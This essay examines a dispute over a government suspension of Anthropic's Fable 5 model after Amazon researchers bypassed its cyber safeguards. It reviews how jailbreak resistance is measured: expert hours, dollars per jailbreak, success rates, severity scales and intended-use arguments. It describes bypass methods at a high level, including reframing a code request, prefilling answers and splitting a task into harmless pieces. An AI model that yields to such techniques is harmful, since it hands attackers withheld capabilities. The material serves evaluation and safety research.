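David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, gave the government's account on X the day after the shutdown. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted one, as Tom's Hardware reported. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls but wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

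Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it relied on safeguards to justify giving the public the same underlying model. Amazon's researchers got past one of those safeguards within two days by changing what they asked for. Officials who heard this on a Thursday evening could not have known whether the technique worked only on simple flaws. If it also worked on difficult ones, anyone with an account might have had access to abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Finding out whether it did would have justified a pause of a few days.

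Anthropic's admission that jailbreaks were likely did not reassure the administration. An official told Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and had distributed the model anyway. Sacks said that Anthropic had insisted for years that safety must come first, and accused it of putting the continued sale of a consumer product ahead of safety.

The two sides disagree about whether Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic initially took the position that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes but was willing to keep talking about a fix. All of these sources are anonymous except Sacks, who was defending a decision by the administration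 he advises.

### Anthropic's reply, and Moussouris's

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company said it had never promised perfect resistance, which it suspected no developer could achieve. It had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it study and stop jailbreaks, although this was costly for its business.

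Anthropic also objected to the standard it thought the government was applying. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The administration's standard seems to have been narrower. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic's argument therefore applies only to models at least as capable as Mythos, though every leading developer could expect to build one eventually.

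Moussouris thought the controls were misguided for a different reason. She argued that the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders is repair code, explain why the repair matters and test it, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She wrote that such work was "not a guardrail bypass". Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she called it "the model working as intended" and said Anthropic was not paying her.

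But she also told TechCrunch that the method in the paper "is a guardrail bypass technique", according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. She said other models often need no bypass because they don't refuse the direct request. Her statements conflict if "bypass" has one meaning, but she may have meant that the researchers got around a refusal without getting anything the safeguards should withhold from a defender. That position is reasonable, but it implies that Fable 5 was refusing something it should have allowed.

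The participants were arguing about three questions at once: whether Anthropic's safety claim was false, whether Fable 5 was dangerous, and whether withdrawing it was a proportionate response. A model can be dangerous even if everything its developer said about it is true. If a developer makes a false claim about a harmless model, it should correct the claim, but nobody needs to withdraw the model.

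### Was the claim false?

Amazon's researchers got a blocked answer out of Fable 5 with a technique for getting code repaired. This would refute Anthropic's claim that the model was "safe for general use" only if the claim meant that nobody could ever get such an answer, and Anthropic ruled out that meaning in the same launch post. It said more specifically that testers had not found a universal jailbreak, and the code-repair technique is not a universal jailbreak.

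No developer could truthfully claim perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Pillar Security, a company that protects AI systems, pointed out that on the day Fable 5 came out, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev that any finite set of guardrails lets some adversarial input through. The proof shows that such an input exists, but Anthropic's claim was about how much work it would take to find one that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

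The Amazon report does more to undermine the impression the launch results gave. Fable 5's perfect score against an outside partner's known jailbreaks can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what happens when a programmer simply asks for something slightly different. 0DIN, a company that sells a tool for scanning models, also found that 11 jailbreaks from a catalogue of known ones worked on Fable 5 before the suspension cut its testing short. It may have used other techniques or milder requests than Anthropic's partner did. From the same catalogue, 91 had worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, which supports Anthropic's claim that the new safeguards were much stronger than its old ones.

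Anthropic counts fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign in its list of intended blocks, and most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was material that it was willing to provide or blocked only as a precaution. The code demonstrating an exploit is different, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits and makes no exception for exploits that other models could write. The classifiers therefore seem to have failed, in a small way, to block something they were meant to block, even if the code gave an attacker nothing new.

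In talks with the administration, Anthropic officials said that the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, but by 30 June the company was calling it a bypass and a "borderline case" for the safeguards. The later description is more accurate. The finding shows that the filter depended heavily on how a user framed a request, though it does not refute what Anthropic had specifically claimed.

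### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. So these particular outputs gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already easy to get.

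The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the outputs but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers tested the model on known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, which is a sensible way to check whether it finds flaws that are there but a poor way to learn whether it can find flaws that no other model can. The missing experiment would apply the same technique to difficult code and compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5. If Fable 5 found nearly as many flaws as Mythos 5, the bypass would be serious even if the first examples were easy. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has described only the comparison with weaker models.

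Mythos was unusual because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human direction. Kahn notes that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Nothing in the public descriptions of Amazon's report resembles that, and the researchers had to do several steps by hand.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter from security professionals asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures. The signatories argued that reviewing code for flaws should not count as an offensive ability, and that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same work. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They also argued that defenders needed the best tools because Chinese models were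 only months behind.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position. On 30 June, the company wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If the signatories were right, Anthropic had less reason to keep Mythos from the public. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the controls, but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

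Amazon also sounded less worried in public than its calls to Washington suggest. Amy Herzog, the head of security at its cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 offered better reasoning in most fields "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities". This need not contradict the report, since a company can find a flaw worth investigating and still consider the product acceptable.

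The administration could reply that the danger lay in the underlying model, and that the jailbreak was only a sign that the safeguards might not contain it. That view is coherent, but to act on it, officials needed some evidence of how much of the model's ability the safeguards were failing to contain, and the publicly known examples provide very little.

### Was withdrawal proportionate?

Officials gave more than one reason for the controls, and a better filter on Fable 5 would have addressed only one of them. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks, Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). According to a source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese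 access* (Albergotti, 2026), the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

The additional reasons are more plausible because the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately removed some of Fable's safeguards from that model, so a way around those safeguards was an odd reason to restrict it. Suspected access by a foreign group would be a better reason, but that is a problem with controlling who can use a model, and it would not show that Anthropic's claims about jailbreaks were false.

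Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Hours are a short time to evaluate a technical report, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence that day. Waiting might have done great harm if the technique had exposed the full abilities of Mythos, but acting was certain to do some harm because companies and security teams lost a tool they had started to use. Al Carns, a British MP, said UK hospitals were among the users.

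Some critics of the decision want stricter regulation of AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be justified but need a transparent process and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). He questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Anthropic was then in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a clear and fair law.

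On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick detailed questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they said they understood the order to be an "is informed" notice. Such a notice tells a particular company that it needs a licence, in this case under a rule about foreign military intelligence. The members asked what facts supported a finding of risk under that rule, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether other available models had the same ability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

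These are the right questions for judging proportionality, and most of them don't depend on whether the jailbreak was "real". On the public evidence, a brief pause to test the technique on harder code would have been easy to defend, but cutting off every foreign user of both models was not, at least based on Amazon's report alone. The administration may have had further evidence, about China or anything else, that would change this judgement.

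### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an improved classifier that, by the company's own measurements, blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported this figure. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

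The figure applies to only one technique for getting this help. Even with that technique, if each independent attempt had a 1 percent chance of working, a person would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries, though monitoring might detect someone who tried that often.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She seems to have been too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed, but partly right about the side effects. Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and promised to refine it. The fix therefore made Fable 5 less useful to programmers to block something that, according to Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 could do anyway.

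Both sides can find support in this outcome. Sacks had said the problem should be easy to resolve, and Anthropic produced a fix within weeks. But the company needed far longer than 90 minutes, and it still maintained the behaviour was routine defensive work. Anthropic's ability to block the technique does not show that the technique was dangerous.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, government testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got around. But Anthropic doesn't describe the tests or give the results, so an outsider can't tell how long CAISI's testers spent or whether they ever got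 past the safeguards.

### Pliny's claims and the search for a universal jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents together to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. 0DIN names this jailbreak as the immediate cause of the government's order. Anthropic and Axios point to Amazon's report instead, and their accounts are more detailed.

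Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim in a reply to SecurityWeek, which published *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not switch off the classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of his examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

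If Anthropic is right about the outputs, Pliny's examples don't refute its claim about dangerous help. But its definition of a "true" jailbreak is much narrower than the usual one. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so an input that defeats it is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if a classifier would have blocked more harmful outputs. Three weeks later, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, including "minor" ones that unblock nothing harmful. Under that definition, it could have accepted that Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5 and still denied that the result was dangerous. Anthropic's later proposal for grading jailbreaks by severity makes this distinction easier to state.

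A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence against the launch claims than anything Pliny or Amazon's researchers are known to have found. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found one for Fable 5, though expert testers were still trying. By then, the public had been able to use the model for less than four days, so the statement rests mainly on invited testers' work. It is unclear whether anyone has confirmed a universal jailbreak since the model returned.

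## How can a claim say which attackers it covers?

Burglary-resistant safes carry ratings for how many minutes they withstand a skilled person with a specified set of tools. A 30-minute rating is false if a burglar opens the safe in ten minutes with the listed tools, but not if he takes two hours or uses a tool that the rating leaves out.

Researchers judge a defence for an image classifier only against its stated threat model. A developer who reports that 1,000 hours of attacks on a language model produced no universal jailbreak has stated only part of a threat model, because the attackers' skill, methods and access matter as much as the time they spent.

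In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a threat model for jailbreaks in three parts: a rule for deciding which answers count as harmful, a distribution of the harmful requests attackers might make, and the conditions of the attack. These conditions include the attackers' resources and information, and whether they can practise on the product itself or must develop their technique on another model and hope it transfers. Threat models of this kind have shaped security research on machine learning, but the researchers found them "largely absent" from AI red-teaming.

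A claim that covers only inexperienced attackers can still fail if an expert posts a technique online and inexperienced attackers copy it. The claim therefore depends on how hard it is for experts to discover a technique and how quickly the developer can block it once it spreads.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute's December 2025 report compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours and a new technique, or about 40 times the effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. By then the institute had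 found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

These figures support a claim that defences delay attackers, but not that they prevent attacks. Delay can still be valuable. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems give society time to prepare before cheap, unguarded systems reach the same abilities.

A result measured in hours for one model doesn't apply to the developer's next model, even if that model is more capable. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the effort companies put into them.

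Xander Davies (2025), describing the institute's work in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, called time "a pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering the public vulnerability. If nobody had published it, the first system might have looked much stronger. The time also depends heavily on the subject of the request. For one model, Davies and his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the 40-fold difference between the two unnamed systems may be a difference between companies.

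UK AISI's experts are good at jailbreaking, which is a different skill from making a weapon. The institute cautions that its compliance figures may not indicate risk, because they don't measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. Its figures for how many hours a jailbreak takes can also go out of date. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

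### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the same kind of effort in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four leading closed models on five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

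For each model and subject, the researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it passed three rounds. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75 percent of the full set of 72. An attack worked on a request only if automated judges found that the model's answer complied, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list.

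| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every subject |
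| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every subject |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. That figure is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it works reliably. To estimate this attacker's cost, Timm and colleagues multiply the price of an attempt by the number of techniques tried and the attempts spent on each, with a correction for techniques that are nearly the same. By this method, jailbreaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every subject. For cyber threats, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs $24 by the first method and $206 by the second. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers tried, so the ranking is more dependable than the prices.

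The prices cover only the use of the model by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so a person with $58 and no toolkit might not be able to jailbreak Grok 4.5. The prices also don't include the risk that a developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

Testing found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but the automated judges may have missed one. In a sample of 600 answers checked by people, the judges had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only about 67 percent of them and would fail the last round. The judges can't have missed that many for every attack, since they passed ten biology attacks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the judges missed about 11 percent of successful jailbreaks.

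The researchers also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires models to withstand known or easily discovered combinations of the listed attacks, using defences that other developers already run in their products. The standard assumes a deliberately weak attacker. A model that fails against this attacker will also fail against a stronger one with the same access, but passing doesn't show that the model would withstand the stronger one. FAR.AI therefore says that withstanding the attacks in its tests is "not a certificate of safety".

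The attacker is weak mainly because the attacks never adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a successful attack by repeatedly testing a live model. These methods take more resources but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. NIST argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their techniques to particular defences.

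According to Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI then blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI later found no universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because the institute's experts attacked an earlier version of the safeguards and were free to look for new techniques.

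An attacker's access can matter more than their money. In a later FAR.AI test, reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), the model gave harmful help on 0.3 percent of direct requests. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, that rose to as much as 99.4 percent. Attackers who can do this hardly need to search for a jailbreak, so a price measured for people who can only send messages would not apply to them.

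### What a search without a result establishes

A run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate, much as a run of harmless answers does for the probability of harm. If none of *n* independent random attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues use it to calculate their figure of $14,200.

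The rule also applies to FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5. None was a universal jailbreak, so at most about 0.3 percent of attacks drawn that way should be universal jailbreaks. But the components allow more than 100 million combinations. If each combination was equally likely to be drawn and the judges made no mistakes, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist among them without contradicting the result. An attacker who knew which combinations to try wouldn't have to spend $14,200.

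A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours has the same limitation. It doesn't show that an attacker needs at least 1,000 hours. Even on the generous assumption that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours without one implies only that the rate is below about three per 1,000 hours, so the average wait for the first could be as short as 333 hours.

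Real searches don't satisfy even that assumption. Many people who each try familiar tricks briefly will mostly repeat one another's work, while a specialist can spend weeks building on partial successes. The calculation applies to more searching by similar people with similar methods and access, and gives no limit for an automated method that nobody used in the test.

By contrast, finding one working universal jailbreak proves that such a jailbreak exists, whatever methods the tester used. The remaining question is whether the claim covered that attacker.

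### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a difference between the rate in a developer's document and an outsider's rate often doesn't mean that either is wrong, because the two may describe different things.

In one study, researchers reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for an established one against the same Llama 2 model. For each request, the new method collected 392 answers and used the one that looked most harmful, while the established method collected only one. Much of the apparent advantage could come from the extra attempts, since even a 1 percent chance of success per try gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

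Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition without any jailbreak. They sent a small Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, sampled 50 answers to each with randomness set very high, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the other study's 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 percent. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition did about as well as a sophisticated attack.

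Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but the researchers thought only one clearly did. If a model answers the harmless requests, the measured success rate of attacks on it goes up even though its safeguards haven't failed.

The judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let *a* be the true rate of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then:

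**ta + f(1 − a)**

Suppose half the answers from each of two models are harmful. For the first model, the judge catches 76 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, but the attack success rate it reports is 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second.

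Results can also vary widely within one company's tests. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19 percent of the time with single messages and 11.16 percent of the time in longer conversations. For three Amazon Nova models, the success rate was lower in longer conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in longer conversations was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. A claim that gives a success rate therefore needs to include the product's settings as well as the attack.

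Researchers have tested Claude Fable 5 in quite different ways. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm. FAR.AI used 1,500 fixed attacks and 360 requests about weapons and hacking. The success rate in the first study could be well above zero without casting doubt on FAR.AI's result. FAR.AI's comparison between four models is more reliable than a comparison across the two studies, because it used the same attacks and requests on each model.

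### Grading what the attacker gains

Time, money and success rates mostly measure how hard it is to get past safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for how much danger a jailbreak creates once someone has it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares CJS to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. Amazon, whose report set off the dispute, is one of the companies helping to draft CJS.

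Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
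- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0.

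The axes separate two kinds of skill that a phrase such as "expert attacker" doesn't distinguish. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using and jailbreaking models. An experienced hacker may be a beginner at jailbreaking, and a claim could cover one kind of expert but not the other.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained something very valuable, and the jailbreak would have received a level above CJS-0. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today gives the attacker nothing new and receives CJS-0.

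The scale thus measures added risk, not safety. Added risk is the right measure for a government deciding whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawal won't protect anyone from an ability that attackers can easily get elsewhere. But it doesn't measure whether the safeguards work. If a developer promised to block every search for software flaws, the jailbreak would show that the promise was false, whether it happened in 2021 or today.

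A CJS score can change without any work by the developer, as can the line between high-risk and low-risk requests in Anthropic's list for its classifiers. FAR.AI's tests suggest that attackers can get some harmful answers from Grok 4.5 cheaply. If those answers count as already available, a Fable 5 jailbreak that produces only the same answers has no capability gain. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and attackers jailbreak both. The second jailbreak could receive CJS-0 because of the first, and each company could later cite the other's model as evidence that its own adds no risk, even though neither model had become safer.

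Because scoring stops when the gain is rated zero, assessors who grade only a demonstration on easy, known flaws, like most of what is public about Amazon's report, could assign CJS-0 and never score the technique's breadth. They need to try the technique on difficult tasks before deciding that the gain is zero.

A developer could use the scale in a safety claim, for instance by saying that it knows of no unfixed jailbreak above CJS-1. To make the claim checkable, it would have to date the claim and list the tools it used as the baseline. Otherwise a critic who jailbreaks the model a year later can't tell whether the claim was false when the developer made it or whether the score has changed since then because the rest of the market has changed.

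## Does output that a user deliberately forced count against the model?

It seems odd to put all the blame on the developer when a user spends 40 hours getting a model to describe a weapon. Some researchers argue that developers can disclaim part of the responsibility for forced output. Others doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety without knowing how people will use it. Both arguments draw on the idea that a model has an intended use.

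### Intended use in model cards

Developers often state a model's intended use in a model card, a short document published with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed these cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after researchers found that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others. A card would name the model's intended uses, intended users and "out-of-scope uses".

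The out-of-scope entry draws on warning labels on food and toys, and on disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. In one example, a model is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". In another, an image classifier is only for black-and-white pictures, and the card recommends a different one for colour. These labels help a cooperative reader avoid a model that would work badly, and none of the examples involves someone trying to cause harm.

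Later model cards also covered deliberate misuse. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) gives counts of 87 for out-of-scope uses and 82 for potential malicious use and misuse in the documentation it examined. Under a template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers should include potential misuse among the out-of-scope uses. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate entry for known problems that the developer can't or doesn't intend to fix. Its example is a language model without protections, for which prompt injections (hostile instructions in the model's input) are out of scope.

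These entries have different consequences for a safety claim. A developer who writes "not for making weapons" has told people how not to use the model. If the developer also claims that the model refuses to help make weapons, a jailbreak is evidence against that claim, whatever intended use the card lists. If the developer discloses in the card that the model has no protections, a prompt injection doesn't contradict the card.

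### Accidents and tricks

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar make the most direct case for discounting forced output in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. Older models such as GPT-3 would produce offensive stereotypes in reply to innocent prompts, which made them too unreliable for a consumer product. Training on human feedback largely solved this. People can still jailbreak a chatbot, but they have to do so on purpose, so developers can "legitimately disclaim some measure of responsibility" for the results. The essay calls it silly to hold the developer responsible when a chatbot insults a user who tricked it into doing so.

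In that example, the person who forced the output is also the person it insults. The argument is weaker when the output helps someone make a weapon, because the people the weapon would hurt had no part in the jailbreak. Whether a claim is true is also a separate question from who is responsible for a harm. Suppose a manufacturer advertises that its photocopier won't copy banknotes, and a forger discovers that it will if he puts them in upside down. The advertisement is false even though the forger is to blame for the forgery.

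Narayanan and colleagues also argue that skilled attackers' ability to defeat refusal training is irrelevant, because refusal training was never a workable defence against them. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight one. This argument is convincing when a freely available model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, but less so when a closed model has abilities that no open one has, as Anthropic said of Mythos 5. Even when the argument holds, it shows only that the jailbreak adds little danger, and the developer's claim could still be false.

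It can also be hard to tell whether a user forced the output deliberately. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a common convention that assigns misbehaviour on non-malicious input to AI safety and misbehaviour on malicious input to AI security. If "safe" covered only non-malicious input, a criminal's jailbreak could never refute a claim that a model was safe, however easy it was. But Rescorla calls the line blurry, partly because users may not know what limits the developer is trying to impose. Models also refuse some harmless requests, which encourages people to try again.

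Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to fix code instead of reviewing it, a request that a programmer might easily type by chance. A programmer who rewords a refused question about her own code may therefore get past a safeguard without meaning any harm. If such a rewording produces harmful output, the model's developer can't dismiss it as something only a determined attacker would see.

When a third party hides a prompt injection in an email, the user hasn't forced anything and may be the victim. Narayanan and colleagues compare this risk to software security, where a single failure can be catastrophic. They prefer to compare bad text from a plain chatbot to failures of content moderation on social media, most of which do little damage individually. They warned that this comparison might stop fitting as AI systems gained autonomy. Rescorla says nobody yet knows how to completely secure AI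 agents, which can take actions such as reading files or sending messages.

### What the model cannot see

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. An attacker can hide the purpose of a request, so the model must either answer requests that look harmless or refuse everyone who makes similar ones. Refusing everyone would block a great deal of legitimate work.

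They give the example of disinformation, where a model that never wrote anything false could still help a propagandist, who might ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information. Someone planning a biological attack would likewise ask mostly about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of not helping.

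An attacker can also split a harmful task into harmless requests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing attack that starts with reading social media profiles, choosing targets and writing personal messages, and ends with using stolen credentials. They say none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's own code contains the plan that connects them. The last task is a poor example, since breaking into accounts with stolen credentials is plainly malicious, but the earlier ones could all be part of an ordinary marketing campaign.

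If an attacker splits a task into *n* requests, the judge H from the earlier formula can return 0 (harmless) for every answer and still return 1 for the whole collection:

**H(y₁) = H(y₂) = … = H(yₙ) = 0, but H(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = 1**

A claim that limits the probability of harm in each answer remains true in this case. To cover split tasks, a developer would have to apply the judge to everything one person obtains from the product. Even that would miss an attacker who got some pieces from another company's model or a textbook.

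Splitting a task differs from a jailbreak because the model answers requests that the developer wants it to answer, and no safeguard fails. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this distinction in 2024, when they called jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and said that they were writing about misuse that doesn't require one. Their argument shows that criminals could find a use for a model even if it resisted every jailbreak, but not that a successful jailbreak is irrelevant to a developer's claim that the model resists them.

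They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. This is a good reply to anyone who promises a model that can't be misused. But AI developers say that their models refuse certain requests, and computer makers don't usually tell customers that their machines will refuse to help with a crime.

The company that hosts a model has information that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its investigators can judge an account by hundreds of requests and treat an attack that has already happened as evidence of the user's intent. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model. A safety claim about a monitored product could therefore cover some tasks split across several requests that a claim about the model alone could not, provided the attacker sends enough of those requests through one account. Monitoring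 doesn't help if the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

### How the argument has changed

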